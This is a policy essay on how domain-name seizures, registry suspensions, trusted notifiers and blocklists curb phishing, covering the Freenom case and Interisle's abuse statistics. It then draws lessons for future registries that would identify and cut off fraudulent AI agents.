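US authorities now seize domain names on a large scale. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes More than 1,000 Internet Domains Used to Illegally Stream* (2026), investigators seized more than 1,000 names in three rounds during the football World Cup, after FIFA helped identify the sites and agents confirmed they were showing matches. In coordinated operations, Colombia blocked 1,140 streaming sites and Brazil blocked 309. Unlike a seizure at the registry, a national block normally takes effect only within that country.

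An order still binds only the companies it names. Aylo, which owns Pornhub, won $10.2 million from the operator of the pirate site PornXP and an order telling registries to disable the site's names and transfer them to Aylo. TorrentFreak's *Court Orders Porkbun and Other Registrars to Hand Over PornXP Domains* reports that Verisign and the .org registry complied. The US registrar Porkbun refused because the order covered registries and Porkbun is a registrar, so Aylo had to return to court to have registrars added. The site's .eu name was still working at that point, since a European registry does not automatically have to obey a US judge.

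State courts can use registries in the same way. In Texas, a county judge ordered the registry to lock a pornography site's name until the owner posts a $9.14 million bond and starts checking visitors' ages (FOX 7 Austin, *Texas court orders porn site to pay $9M bond to unlock domain*, 2026). A site can now lose its .com name worldwide for breaking one state's rules. In *New DNS vulnerability*, a discussion among network engineers, Beecher (2026) warned that if the order stands, a site could lose its name over any alleged breach of any US law, even a local one. "Alleged" goes too far, because Texas already had a default judgment against the company.

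### Two seizures that hit the wrong people

Choosing a domain ending run from another country is a less reliable way to avoid US courts than the engineers' advice suggests. On 13 July 2026 the U.S. Treasury Department imposed sanctions on First VPN Service, which sold anonymity to ransomware gangs, and listed its web addresses. One was a channel on the messaging service Telegram, at t.me/FirstVPNService. Telegram uses t.me for short links, and a registry cannot disable a single page, so the .me registry suspended the whole name. Links that up to a billion people use stopped working for about 19 hours.

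The .me ending belongs to Montenegro. But *Cybercrime link as t.me gets taken down* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the local firm managing it is mostly a partnership between two American companies, GoDaddy and Identity Digital, and that Identity Digital makes the changes to the master list. A country ending protects a name from US orders only if no US company runs the systems behind it.

It is less clear who decided on the suspension. Meduza's *U.S. Treasury sanctions on a VPN service knocked out Telegram’s short-link domain* (2026) relays a comment from Identity Digital that OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, had requested it. The registry's own statement, in TechRadar's *US sanctions on rogue VPN accidentally break Telegram's short links worldwide*, mentions no request, only that the channel was on the list and that the registry "accordingly" suspended the name. If the second account is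 complete, a company afraid of breaking sanctions went much further than any official had asked. The suspension also achieved little, because Telegram's older domain, telegram.me, kept working. Telegram removed the channel once it knew about the problem, so a message on the first day would probably have been enough to get it removed.

This kind of mistake can happen even with a judge's approval. In 2011 US agents obtained a warrant against sites carrying child sexual abuse images and seized mooo.com, a domain whose owner let the public create addresses under it. TorrentFreak reported that 84,000 of those addresses, mostly personal and small-business sites, began showing a banner about child pornography. The authorities reversed the seizure within two days, but the banner took another three days to disappear completely. This harmed the site owners more than an outage would have, because their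 customers and neighbours had seen the accusation. The agency responsible later apologised.

### Reporters with a fast route

Some registries suspend domain names at the request of outsiders without a court order. Under a "trusted notifier" agreement, a registry gives special weight to reports from an organisation with expertise in one kind of harm, and the organisation promises to meet set standards of evidence. The Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network's *Trusted Notifiers* also counts police who have the power to seize names as trusted notifiers, since a registry may choose to act on their reports without making them go to court.

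Identity Digital's *Anti-Abuse Report Q2 2026* (2026) describes two such contracts. One is with the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that verifies reports of child sexual abuse images. The other covers "pervasive and patently apparent" copyright infringement. Under the second contract, the notifier must supply clear evidence and have already contacted companies closer to the content, such as the host.

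Most reports reach Identity Digital by other routes, including its own forms and lists of suspect names. The company runs domain endings with a total of 15.5 million names. Its figures for April to June 2026 show how it handles different kinds of reports.

| Alleged abuse | Names reported | Names Identity Digital suspended |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 23,427 | 5,747 |
| Malware | 1,546 | 334 |
| Illegal sale of prescription medicines | 188 | 121 |
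| Incitement to violence or other unlawful acts | 56 | 13 |
| Other | 62,882 | 139 |

In urgent cases, the registry acts without waiting for the registrar. It put 3,880 names on hold within 24 hours of a report, before referring them to anyone, and suspended another 2,361 after the registrar had a chance to act. Registrars, hosts and owners dealt with some of the phishing names that the registry didn't suspend, so the low proportion it suspended is not a sign of neglect.

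The rows for medicines and incitement concern harms outside ICANN's definition of DNS abuse. Identity Digital acts on them under its own rules, as any registry may. Critics object to this most strongly when the harm lies in published content. When an industry association proposed similar practices for the whole industry, EFF, a digital-rights group, accused it of asking domain companies to become "private arbiters of online speech". A law professor, in an article quoted by CircleID (2017), argued that ICANN had designed contracts for the new domain endings that allowed registries to enforce copyright privately, and had secured no procedural protections for the registrants affected.

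Identity Digital answers that its agreements include due process standards, but the standards it lists cover the notifier's evidence and earlier reports to other companies, not the registrant's right to reply. A US seizure warrant also gives the owner no hearing beforehand, but a judge reads the evidence first and the owner can challenge the seizure in court. A registrant who loses a name because of a notifier's report has to persuade the registry that acted on the report.

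The objection is weak against the Internet Watch Foundation, because the material it targets is illegal almost everywhere and its staff look at each page. It is much stronger for copyright, where a site may have a licence or a legal exception that the complaining industry would prefer to ignore. A registry could limit the fast route to harms for which no such defence exists, and send other complaints to a court.

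### Lists that browsers and mail services use

Anyone can compile a blocklist. Among the best-known sources are Spamhaus, PhishTank, OpenPhish, the Anti-Phishing Working Group and Google's Safe Browsing. They collect reports from the public and from companies, and some also use automated systems to find suspicious sites. A mail service can look up the domain names in a message's links and, if one is listed, reject the message or put it in the spam folder. A browser can show a warning instead of the page. Network operators and registries also use the lists. About half of the phishing reports that Identity Digital, a registry, counted came from them.

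A blocklist can list a name without the registrar's cooperation, but the name still works for anyone whose software does not check that list. People can also click through a warning. *Phishing Landscape 2024* (2024), a study by the consulting firm Interisle, reports that Safe Browsing listed more than 1.8 million phishing sites and sent more than three million warnings a day. The firm suspects that many users misunderstand or ignore the warnings. The lists also lag behind the fraud, because somebody usually has to notice a site before it is listed. In Interisle's *Phishing Landscape 2023* (2023), about a third of the phishing names under generic endings were in use within 48 hours of first appearing.

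If a blocklist wrongly includes a hotel's domain name, the hotel's booking confirmations start landing in spam folders, and it may learn of this only when guests complain. It then has to find out which list is responsible and ask that list's compiler to remove the name. Spamhaus takes removal requests on its website, and Google lets a site's owner ask for a review. If the hotel does nothing, how long the entry lasts depends on the list. Dave Piscitello, a partner at Interisle, told Krebs on Security (2023) that some lists drop an entry after 14 days, some after 30, and some never, and that outsiders cannot see how compilers decide on removals.

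ICANN has no contract with blocklist compilers and cannot order them to correct an error. The main pressure on them to be accurate is commercial, because a mail service whose customers lose genuine messages will stop using an inaccurate list. This protects large senders, whose missing mail gets noticed, better than a small sender such as a single hotel.

### Freenom, the registry that gave names away

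Courts, a trusted reporter and a blocklist all had a part in the case of Freenom, a Dutch company that ran the registries for five country endings: .tk (Tokelau), .ml (Mali), .ga (Gabon), .cf (the Central African Republic) and .gq (Equatorial Guinea). *Freenom is back, but no longer free* (Murphy, 2026) explains that the company gave most names away, took them back when they expired or when it suspended them for abuse, and made money from the visitors who kept arriving. It could therefore make money from the traffic left over from a phishing campaign.

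The .tk domain once had more than 40 million names. Interisle found that Freenom supplied 14% of the phishing domains reported worldwide in 2022, and 60% of those reported under country-code endings in November of that year.

ICANN could do nothing about this directly, because all five were country endings. But it had a contract with Freenom's registrar, OpenTLD, which sold names under generic endings. ICANN had suspended OpenTLD in 2015 for cybersquatting on its competitors and sent it breach notices in 2015, 2017 and 2020.

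Meta, the owner of Facebook, sued Freenom in December 2022. It asked the court to keep the case sealed, was refused, and filed again in March 2023. It claimed $500 million, or $100,000 for each of 5,000 trademark infringements, over domain names such as faceb00k.ga. Freenom was Dutch, but some of the sister companies Meta sued were American, according to an earlier report by Krebs on Security. Meta accused Freenom of continuing to give names to customers it knew were phishing. Freenom replied that Meta had never used a tool that would have let Meta switch off such names itself, and that many of the names were already down when Meta sued. No court ruled on either argument.

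Freenom stopped accepting registrations at the start of January 2023 and blamed technical problems, though many in the industry attributed this to the lawsuit. Gabon took back .ga that June, expecting to delete most of its seven million names, and Mali took back .ml soon afterwards.

ICANN acted later and for other reasons. Between 20 September and mid-October 2023 it sent OpenTLD three breach notices, mainly because customers, including the organising committee of the Paris Olympics, could not renew their names or move them to another registrar. ICANN (2023) gave notice of termination on 9 November. When ICANN looked for a registrar to take over OpenTLD's customers, about 13,555 names had to be moved. Its decision did not affect the millions of names under the five country-code domains.

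Freenom settled with Meta in February 2024. It paid an undisclosed sum, announced that it would leave the domain business, and agreed to treat Meta as a trusted notifier and use a blocklist while it wound down. According to Murphy, the internet-security firm Netcraft found a month later that 12.6 million names under .tk, .cf and .gq had stopped working, almost 99% of those that had worked the month before.

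### Where the phishing went

Freenom's names had almost vanished from phishing reports by April 2023. Interisle counted 426,364 domain names reported for phishing across all providers between November 2022 and January 2023, and 208,031 in the next three months. Freenom's exit probably explains only part of this fall of about 218,000. If its share had been the usual 14%, it would have supplied about 60,000 of the names in the earlier quarter.

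The recovery took less than a year. Interisle's annual figures come from blocklists and so miss some attacks. They show little change in the total but a large change in where phishers got their addresses.

| Reported phishing | May 2022 to April 2023 | May 2023 to April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing attacks | 1,850,392 | 1,897,952 |
| Domain names used | 1,124,679 | 1,117,670 |
| Domain names registered in order to phish | 725,520 | 878,111 |
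| Attacks on subdomain services | 302,086 | 454,948 |
| Share of phishing domains under newer generic endings | 25% | 42% |

The first column includes about four months without new Freenom names, so the comparison understates how much the phishers had to replace. They still replaced what they lost, many by moving to the cheapest of the newer generic endings and others by moving to subdomain services, which let anyone build a free site at an address beneath the company's own domain. Subdomain services are harder to police, because suspending the service's domain would take down all of its customers' sites, as happened at mooo.com.

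Piscitello compared litigation to "a standing eight count", the pause in which a boxing referee checks whether a fighter can go on. Meta's earlier suit against Namecheap had a similar effect: new phishing domains at that registrar fell by more than half in the quarter after the companies settled. The drop at Freenom's domain endings has lasted longer than the pause in phishing overall. Interisle's *Phishing Landscape 2026* (Strutt, 2026) reports that country endings' share of phishing domains has fallen sharply since Freenom's collapse, while the share under generic endings has grown. It also reports that phishing on free web-hosting accounts is rising again.

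In July 2026 Freenom was selling .tk, .cf and .gq names again, from €8.22 a year. The price will deter people who want thousands of names but may not deter somebody who wants one good one. Murphy noticed that facebooklogin.tk appeared to be available.

### Who could cut off an AI agent

No company keeps a master list that every agent depends on, so courts and victims would look for whichever supplier a particular agent cannot do without. For the travel firm whose agent sells nonexistent hotel rooms, that is probably the payment network. Without card payments the fraud earns much less, whatever model the agent uses and wherever it runs, and the network already hears from victims when they dispute a charge. Payment networks can do little about an agent that steals passwords or spreads malware.

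The developer of a hosted model can stop serving the operator's account, and may be able to check the evidence itself because the agent's requests pass through its systems. But the operator can switch to another model, and if the agent then makes mistakes, a fraudster will mind less than an honest firm would. If the agent uses a downloadable model, a cloud host can still stop it, unless the operator owns the machine it runs on.

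Web-protection services, such as Cloudflare, filter traffic for many websites. One such service could block an agent from all the sites it protects at once, including those of hotels that would never have checked an agent registry. This is the nearest equivalent of a blocklist and has the same weakness, because the agent keeps running and can return under another identity.

The mistake that cut off t.me could easily be repeated with agents. A software company might run agents for hundreds of businesses through one account with a developer, and closing that account over one bad customer would stop them all, some halfway through a purchase. Courts and regulators should identify the agent by its cryptographic key or customer account and send the order to the company able to act most narrowly. If that is the software company, it should get a few hours to remove the bad customer before anyone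 closes the shared account. The order must also name the right kind of company, or a host could refuse it because it is addressed to developers, the kind of objection Porkbun made.

The companies holding this power would also be less neutral than a domain registry. Verisign gains nothing when a particular .com site disappears, but a developer that sells its own booking agent competes with some of the operators who rent its model, and could use a doubtful fraud report as an excuse to drop one. Many of the largest model, cloud and payment companies are American, so US courts and sanctions officials could stop agents that are legal where they operate, much as they can take a .com name from a Canadian firm.

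These suppliers will probably want to pool what they know. The Global Signal Exchange already does this for online fraud. Tews (2026), in *The Internet's Continuous Crime Problem*, reports that Google has contributed 1.26 billion signals and used information from Britain's National Crime Agency to trace a network of accounts, which led to arrests. A similar exchange for agents would let a payment network share evidence of fraud with the host that can switch the agent off.

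It would also spread errors. A wrongly listed operator could lose its model, server and card payments on the same afternoon, with each company citing the shared list as its reason. Every entry should include the evidence for it and expire after a fixed time unless somebody renews it, and each company should examine that evidence before cutting anyone off. The exchange should notify the operator and pay for an outside reviewer, whose corrections would go to every company that had received the entry.

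## Whether enforcement reduces abuse

Phishers replaced the names they lost at Freenom within a year, so abuse can fall at one company while the total stays the same. Testing whether ICANN's enforcement reduces abuse therefore requires counting abuse across the whole market, and the counts for 2025 differ widely. Interisle (2026) estimates that criminals bought at least a tenth of that year's new generic names. Identity Digital, which runs hundreds of generic endings, identified 0.15% of its names as abusive.

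### A tenth of new names

The registries' monthly reports to ICANN record 84,961,989 new gTLD names in 2025. Interisle compared those names with eight blocklists, added names from a few criminal campaigns that the FBI, Microsoft and others had documented, and counted each name once. By 18 May 2026, 8,496,811 of the names, or 10%, had appeared on a list.

About 98% of these look like malicious registrations. Interisle judges mainly by age, treating any name blocklisted within 90 days of registration as malicious, because hackers seldom break into a site that new. It also looks for brand names, words such as "login", and signs of batch registration. NetBeacon classed a lower share of phishing domains, 84%, as malicious registrations, probably because its figure includes older names, whose owners have had time to build websites that hackers can break into.

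Five registrars sold half of the malicious names. The table adds three smaller ones with high rates.

| Registrar | New gTLD names in 2025 | Malicious and blocklisted by 30 April 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynadot | 4,900,809 | 1,029,018 | 21.0% |
| Gname | 2,481,620 | 997,771 | 40.2% |
| Namecheap | 10,204,514 | 816,805 | 8.0% |
| NameSilo | 3,028,042 | 621,268 | 20.5% |
| GoDaddy | 12,369,981 | 586,799 | 4.7% |
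| Hosting Concepts | 730,938 | 213,225 | 29.2% |
| NiceNIC | 180,404 | 157,970 | 87.6% |
| MainReg | 29,666 | 25,435 | 85.7% |

GoDaddy is in the top five because it is the largest registrar, but its rate is low. Hosting Concepts is the registrar of pro-belfius.com. NiceNIC, which published the summary of ICANN's first two years of enforcement, had the worst rate of any registrar with at least 10,000 malicious names.

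Closing the worst registrars would barely change the total number of malicious names. If NiceNIC and MainReg had both shut down before 2025 and their criminal customers had given up, there would have been about 2% fewer. Trustname, the only registrar to lose its accreditation for breaching the 2024 duty, had fewer than 1,500 names of any kind. If Dynadot, Gname and NameSilo had instead brought their abuse rates down to Namecheap's 8%, the total would have fallen by more than a fifth, assuming the criminals did not go elsewhere.

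Abuse is also concentrated among the companies that run domain endings, with eight of them running the endings that contain 92% of the malicious names. One of the eight ran .top, where criminals kept buying names after the registry responded to ICANN's 2024 breach notice with new systems. Almost 1.8 million of the .top names sold in 2025, or 34.6%, were malicious and blocklisted. This doesn't prove that the new systems failed, because Interisle counts a name suspended within an hour the same as one that stayed online all year.

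### From 8.5 million to 16.8 million

Interisle thinks there are about twice as many malicious names as the blocklists caught. Some criminals leave a name unused for months because security systems treat new names as riskier, so more of the 2025 names will reach the lists during 2026. In the previous year, 2.32 million names from 2024 joined the lists between June and December. Interisle therefore adds 2% of all 2025 registrations, which brings the total to about 10.1 million. It then multiplies by five-thirds to account for names that criminals bought but no list caught, which gives 16.8 million, or 20% of the year's new names.

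In *Detecting Malicious Domain Registration Batches*, ICANN researchers Cheadle, Gañán and colleagues looked for groups of names registered through the same registrar within seconds of one another and using the same name servers. They kept groups of 10 to 1,000 names with similar spelling. If one name in a group was on a blocklist for phishing, malware or botnet control, they treated the others as probably malicious too. This added roughly two names for every three already listed, bringing the total to about five-thirds of the listed number. A registrar checked a sample of the groups against its customer accounts, and in every group of ten or more the names belonged to one customer.

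The method is sound, but Interisle's use of the ratio probably counts some names twice. Cheadle and colleagues studied names from the first three months of 2025 and tracked the blocklists only until the end of May. A name first blocklisted in June counts as missed in their ratio, although Interisle already includes it in the 10.1 million. Their ratio also leaves out names listed only for spam, which Interisle counts.

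Interisle's own case studies give lower ratios. It searched three endings for unlisted names that matched blocklisted ones, and found 38% more names in .pink, 41% more in .loan and 63% more in .gift. Adding the same percentages to the 10.1 million blocklisted names gives a total of 13.9 to 16.5 million, or 16% to 19% of the market. These endings are hard to generalise from because there are only three, all small and popular with the same criminal network. Others can repeat the 10% count with the same lists, but the 20% is a rough estimate that may be somewhat high.

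### What a blocklist entry proves

Domain companies object to the 10% as well. In CircleID's *What the Interisle Report Reveals, and What It Doesn’t, About DNS Abuse*, Christian Dawson of the i2Coalition, a trade group for infrastructure companies, points out that Interisle counts every name on a blocklist, even if the list's compiler has not tied it to a particular kind of abuse. Some of the names belong to suspected scams or to products that spammers advertise, which ICANN's definition of DNS abuse leaves out. Dawson also argues that registries and registrars should not treat a listing on a reputation list as evidence for suspending a name.

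Karen Rose and Greg Aaron, two of the study's three authors, replied two weeks later on CircleID with *What the i2Coalition Article Misses About DNS Abuse*. They argue that security professionals build these lists from abuse they have observed, and that the lists protect billions of people every day but understate the problem. They also accuse Dawson of concentrating on what companies do after abuse starts, and argue that the scale of the buying calls for prevention.

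ICANN's researchers joined in on 10 August, warning against treating every blocklisted name as confirmed DNS abuse, according to *DNS Abuse and Criminal Infrastructure*, a CircleID article by the consultant Andrew Campling. They also criticised Interisle for citing established methods without properly explaining where it departed from them. Campling accepts this but replies that a name in criminal hands is dangerous whether or not it meets ICANN's definition of DNS abuse.

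Dawson is right that the 8.5 million names are not 8.5 million breaches of contract, because the 2024 duty requires evidence about a particular name. But Interisle set out to measure how much of the market depends on criminals, and a blocklist is reasonable evidence for that. A fake investment site harms its victims whether or not ICANN calls it DNS abuse. Meta and the blocklist companies Spamhaus and SURBL sponsored the study, although Interisle says they did not influence it.

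There is good evidence that blocklists miss many abusive domain names. In May 2025 the US government sanctioned Funnull, a network that hosts scam sites for gangs in Southeast Asia, and the FBI released a list of more than 332,000 domain names on Funnull's systems. Only 56.6% of them ever appeared on the blocklists that Interisle monitors.

Registrars and registries also removed few of the blocklisted names in the Funnull cases. In .loan, they had taken 7% of 76,892 blocklisted names out of service before the names' first anniversary. By September 2025, the figures were 16% in .pink and 9% in .gift. In all three endings, every unlisted name that matched the blocklisted ones was still in place. Many of Funnull's sites offered gambling or fake investments, which fall outside the 2024 duty, and there may have been no complaint about most of the names. But a registrar could easily have got rid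 of this customer, because the names in .loan included long runs of consecutive numbers, such as 27272.loan.

### Why one registry counts 0.15%

The NetBeacon Institute uses fewer sources than Interisle and counts only phishing and malware. Interisle reports that the lists NetBeacon uses contained 375,311 different names in 2025, compared with 14.9 million on Interisle's own lists. The 14.9 million exceeds the 8.5 million because it includes names of every age and under every kind of ending.

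Different definitions explain only part of the gap between the two organisations, although Dawson attributes the gap to them. Interisle compared the counts for phishing alone in November 2025 and found 299,369 names to NetBeacon's 28,076. Both were counting phishing, so the tenfold difference must come mainly from their sources. Interisle takes phishing entries from Spamhaus and SURBL as well as from lists devoted to phishing, and the lists overlap little. NetBeacon's numbers are therefore a poor guide to the total, though they can still show a trend if its sources stay the same.

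Identity Digital's 0.15% is lower still. It is a share of all the company's names, old and new, while Interisle's percentages cover only new names, and old names are rarely malicious. This difference explains only part of the gap. Identity Digital had 15.5 million names in mid-2026, and 0.15% of that is about 23,000. Interisle found 1.2 million malicious names from 2025 under the company's endings, which would be nearly 8% of the same 15.5 million. In .mobi alone it found 141,483, six times the 23,000 calculated for all the company's endings together.

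Most of the difference must come from what each organisation accepts as proof. Identity Digital asks people who report abuse for documentation such as screenshots, and says that public discussion relies too much on unsupported or duplicated reports. That standard makes sense for suspending a customer's name, where a mistake can close an honest business, but it is less suited to estimating how common abuse is, because every malicious name that nobody documents counts as clean.

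### What phishers look for

Abuse clusters at particular registrars and top-level domains, and ICANN funded a study of why. In *INFERMAL*, Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues (2025) collected 534,000 phishing addresses that three blocklists published between August 2023 and January 2024. To leave out hacked sites, they kept a name only if it was less than 90 days old when listed and a registrar or registry suspended it within a month. After they dropped registrars without price data, 14,474 names at 31 registrars remained. They also sampled about 15,400 legitimate names for comparison.

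The researchers then recorded 73 features of each registrar and domain ending, including prices, payment methods and free extras. They tested some features themselves by trying to open accounts with an email address that had no @ sign, and by adding names such as facebook-login-page to the shopping basket without buying them. Only two registrars refused such a name.

The statistical model used pairs of registrar and domain ending, such as NameSilo with .top, to estimate how the number of malicious names in a pair changed with each feature when the other features stayed the same.

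| Feature | Malicious names |
|---|---|
| Each dollar off the price | 49% more |
| Free services such as web hosting | 88% more |
| Software access for opening accounts or registering names automatically | 401% more |
| Restrictions on who may register | 63% fewer |

A rise of 401% means five times as many names. The effect of price normally compounds in models of this kind, so a price cut of two dollars would be associated with more than twice as many malicious names. Half of the phishing names cost $2 or less. On average they cost $4.71, against $8.62 for legitimate names, according to ICANN's *Insights and Clarifications on the INFERMAL Study* (2025). However, some phishers will pay more for a good name. For example, usps.bar, which imitates the US postal service, was priced at $69.

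These are correlations. ICANN stresses that the 401% depends on everything else in the model, and that the data show which services a registrar offered, not whether the phisher used them. A registrar with automated access may also court large buyers in ways the researchers did not record.

The model is also better at explaining where phishers register names than at predicting how many phishers there would be if every registrar changed its practices. If one registrar charges a dollar more than its rivals, phishers can go to the rivals. An earlier study cited by Nosyk and colleagues found that spammers switched to other endings when China's registry raised its minimum price from about 15 cents to $10 and tightened its requirements. If every new name in the world cost a dollar more, phishers couldn't avoid the increase by switching, and the model can't show how many would stop. The increase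 would total roughly $85 million a year under generic endings, and honest customers would pay most of that.

The restrictions probably turn away some honest buyers too, although ICANN's summary describes them as having almost no downside and says they did not appear to put off honest customers. In a second model, which compared malicious names with honest ones, restrictions lowered the chance that a name was malicious by only about 19%. The 63% and 19% figures measure different things, but if restrictions removed 63% of the malicious names and none of the honest ones, one would expect the second effect to be much larger. The quality of the checks also matters. Denmark's .dk and China's .cn both require proof of identity, yet ICANN describes .dk as having little abuse and .cn as among the most abused endings.

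The most awkward finding for ICANN's enforcement is that the speed of suspension had little effect on how much abuse an ending or registrar attracted. A phishing campaign can pay for itself within hours, so a phisher may not care whether the name lasts two days or ten. But the researchers excluded every name that stayed online for more than a month, so they could compare fast registrars with slower ones but could not test what happens at a registrar that ignores complaints, as Trustname did. Even if quick suspension never discourages the phisher, it protects the people who would have clicked on the link the next day.

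### Selling names by the thousand

Interisle estimates that 88% of the blocklisted names from 2025 were bulk registrations, which it defines as ten or more blocklisted names at one registrar with no more than ten minutes between one registration and the next. This estimate is probably too high. At Dynadot, the average gap between registrations of names that were later blocklisted was 31 seconds, so unrelated buyers could easily form a "batch" by chance. Interisle says that names in a batch usually share name servers and look alike, but it confirms this only for the large batches.

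Cheadle and colleagues counted domain names as a batch only if they were registered seconds apart. They found that 47% of phishing names and 65% of spam names were registered in batches, or 24% and 46% after they removed the less reliable groups. Their method would miss a criminal who spread purchases over a day, so the real share probably lies between their figures and Interisle's.

On 25 November 2025 the Japanese registrar GMO, which was offering .bond names for about 75 cents each, sold 10,848 of them in a little over five hours. All were meaningless strings of letters and digits, and all were later blocklisted.

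Such prices come from competition among registries, which give registrars a discount or rebate on the first year in the hope that customers will renew at full price. Criminals rarely renew. Only 0.5% of the .bond names due for renewal in 2025 were renewed, compared with about three-quarters for .com. Interisle thinks some companies still gain from these sales, or at least don't lose enough to refuse them. Criminals don't seem to pay mostly with stolen cards, because registrars would then cancel many names within days to get their money back from the registry, and they cancel few.

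A registry can sell names at a low price without attracting criminals on this scale. The .xyz ending roughly doubled in size in 2025, and only 18.7% of its existing names were renewed, but no more than 3.8% of its new names were malicious and blocklisted. Interisle could not work out how the registry managed this. The example supports Identity Digital's argument that a low renewal rate does not prove abuse, and it suggests that registries have more control over who buys their names than some of them admit.

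ICANN's summary suggests that registrars reserve automated access for customers they have vetted. An honest company with hundreds of names needs such access, but a new customer seldom does. In 2024, GoDaddy restricted parts of its system to customers with a minimum number of names or a paid membership. ICANN has no such rule. The GNSO dealt first with checks on a customer's other names and left automated bulk access for new customers until later. That order is questionable, because the checks begin only after one name has done harm, while a limit on new accounts would stop many batches of names before anyone received a message. Each registrar also has a reason not to act alone, since honest bulk buyers might move to a competitor with fewer rules.

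Registries can also use their discounts to reward registrars that keep abuse low. Identity Digital reserves the right to withdraw promotional prices from a registrar whose sales repeatedly lead to spikes in abuse, though it does not say in its report how often it has done so. Registries could go further by paying the discount as a rebate several months after the sale, and only on names that had not been suspended in the meantime. A registrar that sold 10,000 names to a phisher would then pay full price for any that were suspended, which would give it a reason to check the customer before the sale.

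### Whether abuse fell after April 2024

None of the published counts fell after the new duty took effect. In URLAbuse's *topDNS presentation*, NetBeacon's July figures for malicious registrations fell by 14.6% between 2022 and 2023, rose by 60.9% by 2024, and rose by another 8.1% by 2025. The slower growth in the last year could be cited in support of the duty, but a second series in the presentation, which matches Interisle's annual phishing counts, grew faster after the change, by 35.8% compared with 21.0% the year before.

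The number of names is also a bad test of this duty. A name usually reaches a blocklist before its registrar suspends it, so faster suspension doesn't remove it from the count. Good enforcement could even raise the count, because a phisher whose site lasts a day instead of a week has to buy more names to reach the same number of victims. Interisle's *Phishing Landscape 2025* (2025) hints at this. It counts nearly two million attacks in the year to April 2025, at most about 5% more than a year earlier, while the number of names that phishers registered apparently grew by more than a third. Phishers may have been using up names faster, or they may have moved back from free subdomain services to buying names.

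The period before the duty took effect in April 2024 is also a poor baseline. *Updates on ICANN's Domain Abuse Activity Monthly Reports* (Hernandez Ganan, Lloyd and Tajalizadehkhoob, 2024) describes a surge in reports that began that February and traces it to several factors that affected the underlying data. Freenom's closure had disrupted the figures a year earlier. In 2025 Verisign and others discounted heavily, and the number of generic names grew by 8.1% in one year, compared with 6.2% over the previous three years combined. More cheap names would probably bring more abuse whatever ICANN did.

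A better test would measure how long each malicious name stays online after it first appears on a blocklist. Nosyk and colleagues did this by checking names at set intervals, starting five minutes after listing. Somebody could have run the same measurement before and after the change, using country-code domains as a comparison group because the duty never applied to them. ICANN plans to judge its new reviews of individual companies partly by time online, but that will not supply the missing figures for 2023.

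The duty has probably helped many individual victims but had little effect on the total amount of abuse. ICANN's investigations led companies to act on 25,000 names in two years, about 0.3% of the 8.5 million that went on blocklists from 2025 alone. Registrars may have suspended many more names for fear of an investigation, but nobody has measured that. The evidence on price and automation is imperfect, but it suggests that what happens before a name is sold affects abuse more than the duty does.

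### What these findings mean for AI agents

A registry of AI agents would have to decide how much a new identity costs. GoDaddy's Agent Name Service requires an operator to have a domain name, so a fraudster could qualify for about a dollar. Charging for each agent would work poorly, because an honest firm may need thousands of them. The registry should instead charge once for verifying the operator and require a deposit that grows with the number of agents that can take payments, refundable if the operator keeps a clean record. Free trials need care too, because the free computing time that cloud companies offer new customers is similar to the free hosting in the phishing study.

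Limits on mass creation should apply to each verified operator, not each account. Phishers opened many accounts automatically to get new-customer discounts repeatedly, and an AI agent can fill in a sign-up form by itself. A new operator could start with, say, twenty credentials for agents that handle money, and receive more after a few weeks without confirmed fraud. Agents that only read public pages would not need a limit. A large firm could skip the wait by paying a bigger deposit, and other businesses could plan for the wait if the registry published the rule in advance.

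Someone also has to publish each provider's abuse rate, and it should not be the providers or a company that sells them services. The accrediting body could collect the raw figures and pay a university or a public statistics office to analyse them. Payment networks could contribute the number of disputed charges, and platforms could list the agents they refused and why.

The rate should not be a share of agents, because a provider could quickly lower it by letting customers start many idle ones, much as a large stock of old names lowers a domain registry's percentage. Confirmed frauds per thousand payments would be harder to manipulate, and counting the different operators behind the frauds would show whether one bad customer had caused a spike. The publisher should report suspected and confirmed cases side by side, since the dispute over Interisle's study arose largely from using one number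 for both.

NetBeacon withholds a company's name unless it has been among the ten worst in at least four of the last six months. This protects a provider that had one bad week, but Interisle objects that spikes of abuse often last less than four months, so the rule can hide the ones that matter most. An agent can defraud people much faster than a phisher can build a site, and a four-month delay would make the figures useless to a hotel deciding whose agents to accept. A publisher of figures on agent abuse could instead name every provider each month and print the provider's explanation next to its figure.

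The accrediting body should start measuring before it starts enforcing. If it collected six months of figures and then applied its rules to a randomly chosen half of the providers first, it could compare the two halves to see whether the rules worked. Some fraudsters would move to the providers without rules, which would exaggerate the benefit, so the body should also check whether fraud rose there. Regulators rarely get this chance because they usually write the rules after an industry has grown up, but the designers of agent registries can still build in measurement from the start.

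## Three kinds of misbehaving agent

No agent registry was in general use in 2026, so people harmed by AI agents had to turn to the police, email and blog posts. A system modeled on ICANN's would have helped some of them much more than others, depending mainly on who ran the agent.

### The fraudster who has to come back

The travel firm whose agent sells nonexistent hotel rooms is an invented example, but its owner would work much like a phisher, taking a new identity whenever the old one stopped working.

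Customers would discover the fraud at the hotel's front desk. Most would dispute the charge with their bank or card company, so the payment network would hold the best evidence. One missing booking could be a malfunction, but forty from the same operator would be hard to explain innocently if the hotels confirmed that they had never heard from the operator.

The payment network and the credential's issuer could each act within minutes, but deciding to act would take longer, perhaps days if each insisted on its own proof.

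The law is clear on who should answer for the harm. Taking money for a room that does not exist is fraud, whether a person or a program wrote the sales pitch. An executive order signed in June also tells the US Attorney General to prioritise Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) cases against people who use agents to break into computers (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026, *AI Gone Rogue*). The CFAA is the main federal law against hacking, so the order would cover an operator whose agent stole card numbers from a hotel's systems, but not one who only lied to customers.

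Finding the operator is harder. Warner's draft bill would require providers to link each agent to its human operator's identity, according to CyberScoop. The police would then have a name to start from, although the name might be stolen.

The domain model fits this offender best, because the fraud depends on strangers repeatedly accepting new identities. A phisher can replace a suspended domain name for a dollar or two, but a fraudulent travel firm would have to pass verification, pay a deposit and open an account for card payments each time it took a new identity. Each step leaves a trace that could connect the new firm to the old one. The main risk, which Freenom's closure exposed, is that if one issuer asked fewer questions than the rest, fraudsters would move there, and platforms that accepted its credentials would undo the other issuers' work.

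A fraudster could also avoid the whole system by running a downloadable model at home, emailing victims directly and asking for bank transfers. Issuers, developers and card networks would then have nothing to cancel, though email providers and the victims' banks might still stop some of the messages and payments, as they do with ordinary scams.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

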